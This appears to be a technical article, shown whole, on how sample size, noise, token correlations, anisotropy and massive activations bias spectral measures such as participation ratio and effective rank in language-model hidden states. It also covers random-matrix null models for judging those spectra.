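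When rows differ in length, the 1/P term becomes 1/(Pψ), where ψ is the square of the rows' mean squared length, divided by the mean fourth power of their lengths. Chun and colleagues interpret ψ as the effective fraction of inputs that evoke a large response. If one token in a hundred has a squared length 1,000 times that of the rest, ψ is about 0.012, and 10,000 tokens count as about 120. A matching correction applies to the units. Language models produce a few extremely long vectors, so the uncorrected 1/P term can understate the effect of limited sampling.

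The error is also hard to notice, because repeating the study would give nearly the same wrong answer. Bretherton and colleagues work through a case with a true value of 20 and 100 independent observations, where the estimate averages 16.7 with a standard deviation of 0.7. They compare it with an estimator that uses only how much the observations' squared lengths vary, which gives 20.4 with a standard deviation of 2.8. The second estimator has almost no bias but relies on Gaussian data. It would be useless for hidden states that a network has just rescaled to a common length, because their lengths don't vary.

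### Comparisons between unequal samples

For a layer with a true value of 200, a researcher who uses 100 inputs will report about 66, while one who uses 10,000 will report about 187. The same thing can happen within one study if one category has fewer examples than another. Measures computed from the tokens of a single prompt are particularly at risk, because P is then the prompt's length. With a true value of 50, the formula without its 1/Q term gives 14 for a 20-token answer and 40 for a 200-token answer, so a detector built on such a measure could be detecting length.

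*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) counts the directions needed to hold 95% of the total in a spectrum computed from gradients. It used 2,000 text prefixes for each of five smaller models but only 200 for Mistral-7B, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-R1-14B, whose counts were about 96, 100 and 107. For these larger models, the leading 128 directions differed between two halves of the data, so the paper presents the counts as descriptions of the sample and not as properties of the models. This seems right, since no count from 200 prefixes could have exceeded 200.

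A simple check is to repeat the measurement with fewer inputs and see whether the result changes. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) used 50, 100 and 200 inputs to measure a rank that ignores directions below a threshold. The rank levelled off far below the number of inputs, which is good evidence that the sample size wasn't determining it.

The bootstrap, which estimates error bars by redrawing the sample with replacement, doesn't perform this check. A redrawn sample contains only about 63% of the distinct inputs, and the duplicates act as extra self-pairs. For the participation ratio, this roughly doubles the 1/P term. If the true value were 200 and there were 100 inputs, the bootstrap values would centre on about 40, which is further from the true value than the original estimate of 66.

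A small sample can lower effective rank more than it lowers the participation ratio, because effective rank depends more on minor directions, which take more inputs to find. The earlier spectrum that falls off as 1/i over 2,048 directions had a participation ratio of 41 and an effective rank of 281. With 100 inputs, the participation ratio is about 29, which is 30% too low. The effective rank cannot exceed 99, so it is at least 65% too low.

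### A corrected estimator

Chun and colleagues remove the bias by leaving out the self-pairs. Write Φ_iα for the activation of unit α on input i. Before centring, the participation ratio is a ratio of two averages over pairs of inputs i and j and pairs of units α and β:

numerator = average of Φ_iα² × Φ_jβ²

denominator = average of Φ_iα × Φ_jα × Φ_iβ × Φ_jβ

The numerator is meant to be the square of the average squared activation. When i and j are different inputs and α and β are different units, the two factors are independent, so their product has the right average. If i = j or α = β, the factors share an input or a unit, so the average is usually too high.

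The denominator is more sensitive. When the inputs and units both differ, its products can be positive or negative and largely cancel. If i = j, the product becomes Φ_iα² × Φ_iβ², which is never negative, and the product is also never negative if α = β. These products don't cancel, so they inflate the denominator and lower the ratio.

The corrected estimator averages only over products with i ≠ j and α ≠ β. In the example with 100 inputs of length one, dropping the self-pairs leaves 9,900/49.5, or exactly 200. Centring adds terms that involve up to four inputs, because each subtracted mean is an average over inputs. The inputs in each of these terms must also all be different, so the method needs at least four inputs. A program can compute the full sums and then subtract the terms with repeated indices. The amount of computation grows with the size of the matrix at the same rate as for the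 naive estimate.

One can also correct for inputs alone or for units alone. Correcting for inputs alone suits language models, where every unit is visible.

A small bias remains, because dividing one unbiased estimate by another does not give an unbiased ratio. This bias grows only with γ and vanishes for data with certain symmetries, while the naive estimator has an additional error that grows with γ². With very few inputs, the corrected denominator can fall close to zero by chance and make the ratio erratic. Chun and colleagues point out that the same principle can estimate sums of higher powers of the eigenvalues, which would cover Rényi orders 3, 4 and so on. The correction doesn't carry over to effective rank, which depends on the Shannon entropy, because the entropy contains a logarithm and can't be written as such a sum.

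### Tests of the correction

Chun and colleagues ran the clearest test on synthetic data. Each activation was the inner product of a random 50-dimensional vector for the input and another for the unit, plus a little noise, so the true dimensionality was 50. They varied the number of inputs with 100 units, then the number of units with 200 inputs. The corrected estimate stayed near 50 over wide ranges of both, with a slight error at the smallest sizes. For 200 inputs and 100 units, the formula gives a naive estimate of about 29. The test mostly checks the correction for sampling, because the noise variance was 0.2 and the signal variance was 50.

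They then used four sets of recordings of responses to natural images: calcium imaging of mouse primary visual cortex, electrode recordings from two visual areas in macaques, and fMRI scans of human visual cortex. The true values are unknown, so they took random subsets of images and recording sites and checked how much each estimate changed. The naive estimate was not stable. Correcting only for the number of images left the estimate dependent on the number of recording sites, and vice versa. The fully corrected estimate was the most stable in all four datasets, though this is weaker evidence than matching a known answer, since an estimator could be stable and wrong.

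Chun and colleagues ran the language model Llama 3 on 483 sentences in each of nine languages and recorded the last token's hidden state, which has 4,096 units per layer. They computed a value for each language and averaged the nine. As expected, correcting for units made almost no difference, while correcting for inputs removed most of the dependence on sample size.

With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the naive estimate was far too low at every layer, but it still rose towards the middle of the network and then fell. It also flattened finer variation that the corrected estimate showed. Both results follow from the formula. At a fixed P, a higher true value always gives a higher naive estimate, so the order of the layers is preserved. But the differences between layers shrink. With 48 inputs, true values of 100 and 200 give naive estimates of 32 and 39. A published profile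 across layers can therefore have the right overall shape even when its values are badly wrong, provided that every layer used the same inputs.

The same correction helps estimate intrinsic dimension. Chun and colleagues applied it within small neighbourhoods of a noisy, curved synthetic point cloud. As the neighbourhoods shrank, the corrected value approached the true dimension. The method based on distances to the two nearest neighbours greatly overestimated the dimension, and the uncorrected participation ratio underestimated it.

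### Noise pushes the estimate up

Noise that is equally strong in every direction has the opposite effect, because it adds variance to directions that carry no signal. Suppose 50 of a layer's 4,096 directions have a variance of 1 and the others have none, so the participation ratio and the effective rank are both 50. Adding noise with a variance of 0.01 in every direction raises the participation ratio to 161 and the effective rank to about 700.

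The two biases can partly cancel. With 100 inputs, the noisy layer's naive participation ratio is about 62, fairly close to the true 50, but with 10,000 inputs it is about 158. More data removes the downward bias but not the upward bias from noise, so an estimate that has stopped changing as the sample grows can still be wrong.

Researchers can separate noise from signal by repeating measurements. Chun and colleagues present the same inputs twice and replace each squared activation in the numerator with the product of its values from the two repeats. If the noise averages zero and is independent between repeats, its contribution to the product also averages zero. Neuroscientists use a similar idea to cross-validate whole spectra.

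As Chun and colleagues note, this correction doesn't remove noise that persists from one repeat to the next, such as slow drift. They don't mention that it also fails to remove noise that moves several units together within a repeat. Their proof covers products of four different inputs, but the main term of the denominator uses each input twice, for two units in the same repeat. Correlated noise inflates this term and lowers the estimate. Taking the two units' values from different repeats would fix this.

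A language model normally gives the same activations each time it runs on the same input, so it doesn't have this kind of noise. But averaging activations over randomly chosen contexts adds noise to each row. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) averages each token's state over a set of contexts, then computes the participation ratio across tokens. Averaging over n contexts leaves noise with a variance of about σ²/n in each direction, where σ² measures how much a token's state changes with context. Oskin trained eight copies of a small GPT-2-style model that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. Across these copies, σ² varied by a factor of 700 and tended to be larger in better models, so noise alone could have made the better models look higher-dimensional.

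To correct for noise, Oskin splits the contexts into two halves and computes a separate table of token averages from each. Each entry of the cross-covariance then multiplies one unit's values from the first half by another unit's values from the second. Noise that is independent between the halves averages out, even if it is correlated across units. Averaging the matrix with its transpose makes it symmetric, and the participation ratio is computed from its eigenvalues. This correction changed every model's participation ratio by less than 1. In the early layers, the ratio was about 98 to 107 for models that trained successfully and about 30 to 46 for those that failed, so noise doesn't explain the gap.

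The split removes only the bias from noise, although Oskin presents it as a cure for both biases. The squared matrix still includes each token's comparison with itself, so the 1/P bias remains if the tokens are a sample from a larger vocabulary.

### Tokens from the same text

The sample size in all these formulas is the number of independent inputs, but neighbouring tokens are not independent. They share a topic, a style and much of their context, so their hidden states are similar and each new token adds less information than one from an unrelated text. The effective sample size is the number of independent inputs that would provide as much information as the tokens do.

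In the simplest case, correlations fade over a characteristic distance τ. *Cleaning large-dimensional covariance matrices for correlated samples* (2021) gives the effective size of T such samples as

T × (1 − e^(−1/τ))

which is roughly T/τ when τ is large. With τ = 3, 10,000 samples count as about 2,800.

In language models, the correlations don't fade completely with distance. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured the average inner product between centred, rescaled activations at different distances within a text, in five models from Pythia-160M to Gemma 2 9B. At long distances it levelled off above zero, because all the tokens in a text share an average state specific to that text. The correlation summed over distances grew fairly steadily with depth.

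They used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into more interpretable features, to trace part of the correlation to lasting properties of the text. Removing one feature that stayed active over a long stretch lowered the correlation within that stretch by 3% to 13%, compared with less than 1% for a short-lived feature.

A shared average makes extra tokens from the same text nearly worthless for estimating a pooled spectrum. Suppose each text supplies L tokens and the average similarity between two of them is c, on a scale where a token's similarity to itself is 1. These pairs act as partial self-pairs, and the argument about squared cosines gives roughly

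effective number of tokens = P / (1 + (L − 1)c²)

If c is 0.2, 10,000 tokens from ten texts count as about 244 independent tokens. A layer with a true value of 200 would then measure about 110, compared with 196 if all 10,000 tokens were independent. Making each text ten times longer raises the effective number of tokens only to 249, while using ten times as many texts raises it to about 2,440.

Correlations between tokens from the same text grow with depth, so the effective sample size can fall from layer to layer even though the token count stays the same. Dimensionality estimated from the pooled tokens of a few long texts could therefore appear to decline in the later layers when the true value is constant. Subtracting each text's average activation removes the part its tokens share, but the spectrum then describes only variation within texts.

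The distinct-index estimator does not solve this problem by itself, because it treats two tokens from the same sentence as different inputs and keeps the pair. One could extend it to exclude every combination containing two tokens from the same text, or use only one token per text, much as Chun and colleagues kept only the last token of each sentence.

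## What would activations without structure look like?

Pure noise in a layer of 4,096 units gives a participation ratio of 819 when a researcher records only 1,024 inputs. Without a null model, the researcher could mistake that value for evidence that the network confines most of its variance to a fifth of the available directions. A null model describes the spectrum to expect if a stated kind of structure were absent. A mismatch between the measured spectrum and the null model rules out only that null model, so its value as evidence depends on what the null model assumed.

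### The spectrum of pure noise

The simplest null model fills the activation matrix with independent random numbers that have a mean of zero and a variance of σ². All the eigenvalues of the true covariance then equal σ², but the eigenvalues of a sample do not. In 1967 Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out how they spread when the numbers of units and inputs are both large. Only σ² and the ratio c = d/N matter, where d is the number of units and N the number of inputs. The non-zero eigenvalues fill a range, called the bulk, between

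lower edge = σ²(1 − √c)²

upper edge = σ²(1 + √c)²

and their density at a value λ in this range is proportional to √((upper edge − λ)(λ − lower edge)) / λ. When there are more units than inputs, a share 1 − 1/c of the eigenvalues is exactly zero.

With 4,096 units and 1,024 inputs, c is 4. For noise of unit variance, every true eigenvalue is 1, but 3,072 of the sample eigenvalues are zero and the other 1,024 lie between 1 and 9. The participation ratio is d/(1 + c), or 819, which matches the earlier bias formula for a true value of 4,096. The effective rank is about 904.

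The upper edge is a limit for very large matrices. In a real sample, the largest noise eigenvalue falls slightly above or below it and follows the Tracy–Widom distribution. The typical deviation shrinks as N^(−2/3). In the example, the largest eigenvalue has a standard deviation of about 0.04 and exceeds 9.07 about once in a hundred samples. An eigenvalue of 9.02 is therefore unremarkable, but one of 9.5 almost certainly doesn't come from this kind of noise. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), a study of weight matrices, points out that the right benchmark is the edge plus a margin for these fluctuations.

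### When a real direction shows

Suppose now that a few directions really do have more variance than the rest. This is the spiked covariance model, which the statistician Iain Johnstone proposed. One might expect a spike to become visible as soon as it rises above the noise, but it has to clear a threshold first. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved where the sample eigenvalues end up for any ratio c. If the noise variance is 1 and one direction has a larger true variance ℓ, the largest sample eigenvalue approaches

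ℓ + cℓ/(ℓ − 1) if ℓ > 1 + √c

(1 + √c)² otherwise

In the second case, the largest eigenvalue sits at the edge of the bulk, just as it would if the direction did not exist.

Mathematicians call this abrupt change the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005) proved in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* that, for complex-valued Gaussian data, the largest eigenvalue's fluctuations change at the same threshold. They follow a Tracy–Widom distribution below it and a Gaussian distribution above it, where they shrink only as N^(−1/2). Baik and Silverstein's result concerns only the eigenvalue's position, but it also covers real data and many other distributions.

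The theory is accurate at practical sizes. Baik and Silverstein simulated 1,000 variables and 2,000 samples with spikes of 3 and 4. The formula predicts sample eigenvalues of 3.75 and 4.67 for these spikes. Gaussian data gave 3.78 and 4.59, and data with only the values −1 and 1 gave 3.76 and 4.67.

For a layer of 4,096 units with unit noise, more inputs narrow the bulk and lower the threshold:

| Inputs | c | Range of the bulk | Participation ratio of noise | True variance needed to separate |
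|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 | 1 to 9 | 819 | 3 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 0 to 4 | 2,048 | 2 |
| 40,960 | 0.1 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 3,724 | 1.32 |
| 409,600 | 0.01 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 4,055 | 1.10 |

The earlier two-class example had a variance of 5 along the direction that separates the classes and 1 along the other 4,095. With 1,024 inputs, the class direction produces an eigenvalue near 10, just outside the bulk. The leading eigenvector is still a poor estimate of that direction, since the squared cosine between them is only 0.375. With 256 inputs or fewer, a direction's variance must exceed a threshold of at least 5 to produce an outlier, so the class direction produces none. But a researcher with labels for 256 inputs could still classify new inputs with about 81% accuracy by assigning each to the nearer class average.

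### Total variance or added variance

The threshold is stated in two ways that are easy to confuse. If the noise variance is σ², a direction's total variance ℓ must exceed σ²(1 + √c). Many authors instead write θ for the variance that the spike adds to the noise, so that ℓ = σ² + θ and the condition becomes θ > σ²√c. With c = 4 and unit noise, the total must exceed 3, which means the spike must add more than 2. A direction that meets this condition produces a sample eigenvalue above 9.

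Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, state the threshold for added variance correctly. Ettori (2026), in *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, defines θ as the added variance but requires it to exceed σ²(1 + √c). In the example, that rule would predict no outlier for an addition of 2.5, which actually produces one at 9.1. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) makes a larger error by requiring the true eigenvalue to exceed the upper edge of the bulk, which would put the threshold at 9 instead of 3. Both errors overstate how much variance a direction needs to produce an outlier. They needn't change which eigenvalues a method flags, because flagging only requires comparing sample eigenvalues with the edge.

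### Why a mismatch with noise says little

Language model activations produce eigenvalues far beyond the upper edge, so at least one assumption of the noise model is false. However, several of those assumptions would be false regardless of what the network had learned.

The model assumes independent inputs, but neighbouring tokens are correlated, so they act like a smaller sample of independent ones. Burda, Jurkiewicz and Wacław, in *Eigenvalue density of empirical covariance matrix for correlated samples*, derive the spectrum when correlations decay exponentially over a distance τ. If c is small, the correlations roughly multiply it by coth(1/τ), which is about 10 when τ = 10. With that τ, 4,096 unrelated units and 409,600 tokens, their full formula puts the upper edge at about 1.79, compared with 1.21 for independent tokens. Hundreds of eigenvalues would then lie above 1.21 even though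 the units are unrelated.

The effect can be large when there are fewer samples. In *Robust Scaling in Human Brain Dynamics Despite Latent Variables and Limited Sampling*, Calvo, Martorell and colleagues (2025) simulated 183 unconnected model neurons, each with its own slowly varying input, over a duration of 500. As the inputs varied more slowly, the participation ratio fell sharply and the density of eigenvalues developed a power-law tail proportional to λ^(−3/2), which corresponds to a spectral exponent α of 2 for the ranked eigenvalues. A power-law spectrum can therefore come from autocorrelation alone.

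Comparisons with noise are especially hard to interpret for short windows of text. Ettori's hallucination detector uses about 30 consecutive tokens. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, noise would give 30 similar eigenvalues, between 114 and 161, and a participation ratio of 29.8, almost the highest possible. Distance from the noise model would therefore largely reflect how similar neighbouring hidden states are.

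Unequal variances also produce outliers. With 1,024 inputs, one unit with 20 times the variance of the others gives an eigenvalue near 24, even if it is independent of them. A single extreme value can also produce an outlier, since one activation of 200 adds 200²/1,024, or 39, to its unit's variance. Baik and Silverstein exclude very heavy-tailed data by assuming a finite fourth moment. Standardising every unit fixes the problem when only one unit is extreme, but if 20 units have their extreme values on the same token, one direction still has a variance of about 20.

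It is equally unsafe to assume that everything inside the bulk is noise. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) tested this on weight matrices by deleting singular values on either side of the Marchenko–Pastur edge. Deleting all the outliers in Mistral-7B cut its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, from 62.7% to 26.9%, close to chance, which suggests the outliers matter a great deal. But deleting randomly chosen bulk values, no more than the model had outliers, also lowered accuracy by 6 to 13 points in two Llama models. In LLaMA-3-8B, deleting 7,013 bulk values from one type of matrix cut accuracy from 66.0% to 25.4%.

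These matrices don't fit the model of a few spikes above a noisy bulk well. In LLaMA-2-7B, about 1,500 of the 4,096 singular values in one type of matrix lay beyond the edge of the bulk on average. Dewage and colleagues therefore treat the edge as an approximate dividing line, not as proof that the values below it are noise.

### Stronger null models

A better null model keeps the features of the data that are not in question and removes only the one that is.

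| Null model | What it keeps | What a mismatch can show |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | Matrix size and average variance | Some assumption of the noise model is false |
| Shuffling within each unit | Each unit's set of values | Units vary together, or nearby tokens are similar |
| Shifting each unit's sequence | Each unit's values and autocorrelation | Units vary together |
| Untrained network | Architecture and input text | Training changed the spectrum |
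| Matched prompts | Trained network, wording and length | The spectrum varies with the behaviour |

The easiest improvement is to shuffle each column of the activation matrix separately. This preserves every unit's variance and extreme values but removes the dependence between units. It also removes the dependence between neighbouring tokens, so unrelated units that fluctuate slowly across tokens would still appear related in the test.

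A less obvious weakness of shuffling is that its effect depends on the choice of axes, although the spectrum itself does not. If a researcher first rotates the activations so that the axes are the eigenvectors, the columns are uncorrelated, and with plenty of inputs, shuffling them barely changes the spectrum. The test therefore shows that the individual hidden units are correlated, which is expected in a layer that mixes its inputs through a weight matrix.

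Calvo and colleagues instead shift each unit's whole sequence by a random amount, which also preserves its autocorrelation. Using these shifts on brain scans, they found that the spectra of single participants looked structured mainly because there was too little data. They had 652 time points from 183 brain regions for each of 136 people. From the spectrum they estimated how strongly the regions drive one another, on a scale where 1 marks the edge of instability. The estimate for single participants was about 0.98, and it was still 0.96 after the shifts had destroyed any real interaction. When they pooled all the participants, the estimate was 0.88 before the shifts and 0.01 after.

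A language model would need a variant of this test, because a shift would move the unusual activations of the first token into the middle of the text. With texts of equal length, one could take each unit's values from a different, randomly chosen text. This would preserve the effects of position and each unit's correlations within a text, but break the links between units that depend on what the text says.

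Structure that survives these tests need not come from training. Language itself has structure, and much of it remains in the activations even when the weights are random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained Pythia models with several random versions. One had the weights from before the first training step. Two others had weights redrawn from Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of each trained matrix, and one of these two kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. As a further control, the researchers kept the trained weights but fed in fresh noise for every token, which removes the structure of language.

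Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on each version and used a language model to explain the resulting features and test the explanations. In larger models, the explanations scored similarly for trained and random networks, while those for the noise-input control scored near chance. But features in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in deeper layers, while those in random models tended to respond to only one or a few. The versions with redrawn weights resembled the trained model more closely than the version from before training did. They suspect this is because the redrawn weights preserve the scale of the trained ones. This also makes the redrawn versions a stricter baseline for spectra.

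*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a larger gap between trained and untrained networks in a search for interpretable features. Detection scores (0.5 is chance) were 0.76 to 0.84 in three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in untrained ones, and the untrained models yielded no coherent features. But a broad pattern across the population of activations, an "expanding envelope", also appeared with random weights. Effective rank also summarises the whole population, so it particularly needs an untrained baseline.

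Claims about behaviour need a different control, because the network stays the same and the inputs change. Ettori tests for unfamiliar inputs by comparing web questions with European Union legal texts. These differ in vocabulary, length and format, so their spectra would probably differ even if familiarity had no effect. A fairer test would use pairs of prompts with nearly the same wording and the same number of tokens, and check whether the differences within pairs are larger than when the labels in each pair are swapped at random.

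### What two recent studies can conclude

Kim and colleagues apply the law to the output of attention, the part of each layer that gives every token a weighted average of vectors from itself and earlier tokens. Models often put much of this weight on a few uninformative tokens, called attention sinks, which usually include the first token. A learned gate that scales the output of attention largely removes the sinks. To explain how, Kim and colleagues trained two 410-million-parameter Pythia models, one with the gate and one without. They ran both models on texts of 512 tokens, standardised each unit and computed the spectrum.

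| Measure | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance beyond the noise edge | 68% | 55% |
| Largest eigenvalue, as a multiple of the edge | 18.4 | 12.5 |
| Effective rank | 89 | 153 |

Independent noise would have almost nothing beyond the edge and an effective rank of about 400, so both models' activations are far from noise. The evidence about gating comes from comparing the two models with each other. The edge is the same for both, so it serves only as a common baseline, and Kim and colleagues call the noise model an idealised reference. The gated model's effective rank was 72% higher, but its average accuracy on eight benchmarks was only about one percentage point higher.

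They also took a Qwen model with a gate and replaced the gate with one that scaled all the units of a token equally. This left the spectrum close to its ungated state, so weakening whole tokens is not enough to explain the effect. In another control, they kept the attention weights but randomly reassigned the vectors being averaged. The leading direction then lined up with the sinks more closely than before, so the alignment doesn't depend on a special vector at the sink. These results support the conclusion that gating weakens concentration related to sinks. But sinks account for only part of the concentration, since the largest eigenvalue fell by just 19% when Kim and colleagues removed the directions associated with sinks other than the first token.

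Alpay and Kilictas (2026), in *Latent Object Permanence*, report that activations in larger models change abruptly about 42% of the way through the network, after which the spectrum has outliers and a lower effective rank. They interpret this as a phase transition that underlies multi-step reasoning. But they compare the spectra only with independent noise and report no shuffled, surrogate or untrained control. The comparison supports the conclusion that the activations are not independent noise, which would be true of almost any network processing text. The models also differ in family and training, not only in size.

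Alpay and Kilictas also prove that activations clustered around k prototypes, with equal noise in every direction, have at most k − 1 eigenvalues above the noise level. But a single Gaussian cloud can have the same outlying eigenvalues, as the two-class example showed.

Their main evidence for the transition is a sparsity score, which is 0 when all units have the same magnitude and close to 1 when one unit dominates. In a 30-billion-parameter model, the score jumped from about 0.69 to 0.90 near layer 20. A single unit could cause such a jump. If 4,095 units have Gaussian values with variance 1 and the remaining unit grows from 160 to 600, the score rises from 0.69 to 0.90. If that unit's value also varies widely between tokens, it produces an outlier in the spectrum and lowers the effective rank, without any phase transition.

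## How do anisotropy and outlier dimensions distort the measures?

Suppose a layer's spectrum has 1,000 eigenvalues of 1, and we add one direction with a variance of 1,000. The total variance doubles to 2,000, and the new direction holds half of it. Although the original 1,000 directions are unchanged, the participation ratio falls from 1,000 to about 4, since 2,000² / (1,000² + 1,000) ≈ 4, and the effective rank falls from 1,000 to about 63. The original RankMe, which normalises singular values, falls only to 928, because the new direction's standard deviation is only about 32 times that of the others.

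Trained language models often have directions like this, caused by outlier dimensions or massive activations. An outlier dimension is a single hidden unit whose mean or variance is far larger than the others'. A massive activation is an extremely large value in a few units on a few tokens, typically the first token of a sequence. One huge value can give a unit a large variance, so the two overlap, but they need different remedies.

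### From a narrow cone to a few units

Researchers first noticed the problem through cosine similarity. In 2019 Kawin Ethayarajh measured anisotropy, the uneven use of directions, as the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of randomly chosen words. If hidden states pointed evenly in all directions, this average would be close to zero. In the final layer of GPT-2, almost any two words had a similarity close to one. The hidden states for the whole vocabulary seemed to lie in a narrow cone.

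Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found a simpler explanation. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is a sum over units, where unit i contributes uᵢvᵢ / (|u||v|). They averaged each unit's contribution over 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia, in four models with 768 units per layer.

| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from the top unit | Share from the next two |
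|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 21% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 28% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% |

In two older models that give each word one fixed vector, no unit contributed more than about a tenth. The cone in the newer models therefore lies along one or a few axes. In XLNet's final layer, one unit has a mean of 180, while the others average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. At its mean value, that unit accounts for about 99% of a typical token's squared length.

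The same units also largely determine which pairs of tokens look similar. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed one unit from XLNet's final layer, the new cosine similarities explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones. After they removed three units from GPT-2's final layer, the new similarities explained 23%.

They then tested how much these units matter to the models' predictions by setting one unit at a time to zero in the last four layers and measuring how far the predicted word probabilities moved. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the units that dominate cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. Zeroing a dominant unit often changed predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one, but the dominant units' influence was far smaller than their share of the cosine similarity. This mismatch was milder in BERT. Many of the dominant units respond mainly to full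 stops or to the first position in the text.

### High cosine similarity or a dominant eigenvalue

Other studies measure anisotropy as the leading direction's share of the variance, which can give the opposite answer to mean cosine similarity. Suppose 1,000 uncorrelated units each have a variance of 1 and a mean of zero, except for one with a mean of 100. The mean cosine similarity is about 0.91, which suggests extreme anisotropy, but centring removes the mean, so the participation ratio is still 1,000. Without centring, it would be 1.2. If that unit instead has a mean of zero and a variance of 1,000, the mean cosine similarity is zero, which suggests no anisotropy, but the participation ratio is about 4.

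For vectors of length one, the total variance equals 1 minus the mean cosine similarity over all pairs. Mean cosine similarity therefore measures how tightly the vectors cluster around their mean, while the centred spectrum describes how the variance around that mean is spread across directions.

Timkey and van Schijndel found that subtracting the mean was enough to make cosine similarity more informative in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant units have very high variance as well as large means. High anisotropy measured by cosine similarity therefore doesn't show that the centred spectrum is concentrated.

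### Is anisotropy inevitable in transformers?

Researchers first attributed anisotropy to rare words. Training to predict the next token keeps pushing the vectors of rare and unused tokens in a consistent direction, so the vectors drift together. If this were the only cause, models without rare tokens should not be anisotropic.

*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested this on character, byte, speech and image models. Every character-level model had a high mean cosine similarity in at least one layer, and every layer of every speech model had a mean of at least 0.2. Among the image transformers, MiT and ViT were exceptions, with low values. Most convolutional image models, which combine neighbouring pixels instead of using attention, were also close to isotropic, meaning that their activations had no strongly preferred direction.

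Godey and colleagues argue that self-attention itself favours anisotropy. Each token's attention weights depend on inner products between its query vector and other tokens' key vectors, and a model needs large inner products to focus sharply on a few tokens. In an untrained transformer block, adding the same vector to every input made attention sharper. During BERT's training, the average query and the average key came to point in the same or opposite directions while attention sharpened. This is good evidence that rare words aren't the only cause of anisotropy, but Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that sharp attention requires it.

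Machina and Mercer (2024) showed in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* that the large Pythia models are isotropic. They trace this to the final layer normalisation, which rescales hidden states before the output and which training adjusts towards isotropy. This counterexample refutes the strong claim in the title of Godey and colleagues' paper, but not the weaker claim that attention pushes models towards anisotropy and other parts can compensate.

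The question is still open in 2026, but it has shifted from whether anisotropy must occur to what causes it. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) return to word frequency as a possible cause. They tracked the vectors of individual tokens across training checkpoints and found that frequent tokens moved less. The correlation between frequency and movement was about −0.5 in the Pythia and SmolLM2 families, but about −0.2 and 0.1 in two EuroBERT models, which learn to fill in hidden words. They also found that training gradients were unusually strong along a few directions estimated from the activations, so training may reinforce directions that already stand out.

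Isotropy isn't clearly desirable either. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) argues that perfect isotropy conflicts with the best arrangement for a linear classifier, in which inputs form tight, well-separated clusters. The argument concerns ideal solutions and doesn't cover how trained models perform on new data, but it is a reason not to assume that anisotropy is a defect.

### How one token can dominate a prompt

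Massive activations distort the spectrum even more than outlier dimensions do. Skean and colleagues found that matrix entropy, computed from the tokens of one prompt, falls sharply in the middle layers of many language models and then recovers. They took this as a sign that these layers compress information. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues show in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) that a single token can produce most of the drop.

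Their matrix X has one row per token and isn't centred. Let M be the squared length of the first token's hidden state x₀, and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest squared singular value σ₁² is the largest total that the rows' squared projections onto any one direction can reach. The direction of x₀ is one candidate. Along it, x₀ itself contributes M, and every other row contributes its squared length times the squared cosine of its angle with x₀. If α is the average of those squared cosines, weighted by squared length, then

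σ₁² ≥ M + αR

Writing c for M/R, the leading direction's share of the total is at least

p = (c + α) / (c + 1)

The entropy is highest when the remaining share is spread evenly over the other directions. If the matrix has rank r and p is at least 1/r, this gives

entropy ≤ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(r − 1)

For example, suppose the first token's activation vector in a 512-token prompt is 100 times as long as each of the others and perpendicular to them all. Then M is 10,000, R is 511, c is about 19.6 and p is 0.951. The entropy is at most 0.50 nats (0.72 bits), so the effective rank is at most 1.64. Without the first token, the effective rank would be 511 if the other vectors were all perpendicular to one another.

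| First token's length relative to the others | Its share of the total | Maximum entropy (bits) | Maximum effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 9.00 | 512 |
| 10 | 16% | 8.17 | 288 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.72 | 1.64 |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 0.011 | 1.01 |

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues checked this on models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters. The first token's length typically jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the early layers, and the entropy fell at the same layer. Across models, layer-to-layer changes in length and entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the measured entropy was almost equal to the theoretical maximum. Only the ratio c matters. In Gemma 7B, for example, the first token is long from the start, and the entropy falls when the other tokens shrink.

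They also tested the cause by deleting what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The token's length then stayed within twice that of the other tokens, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, which build up the massive activation in more than one stage, they had to block every stage to prevent the drop in entropy completely.

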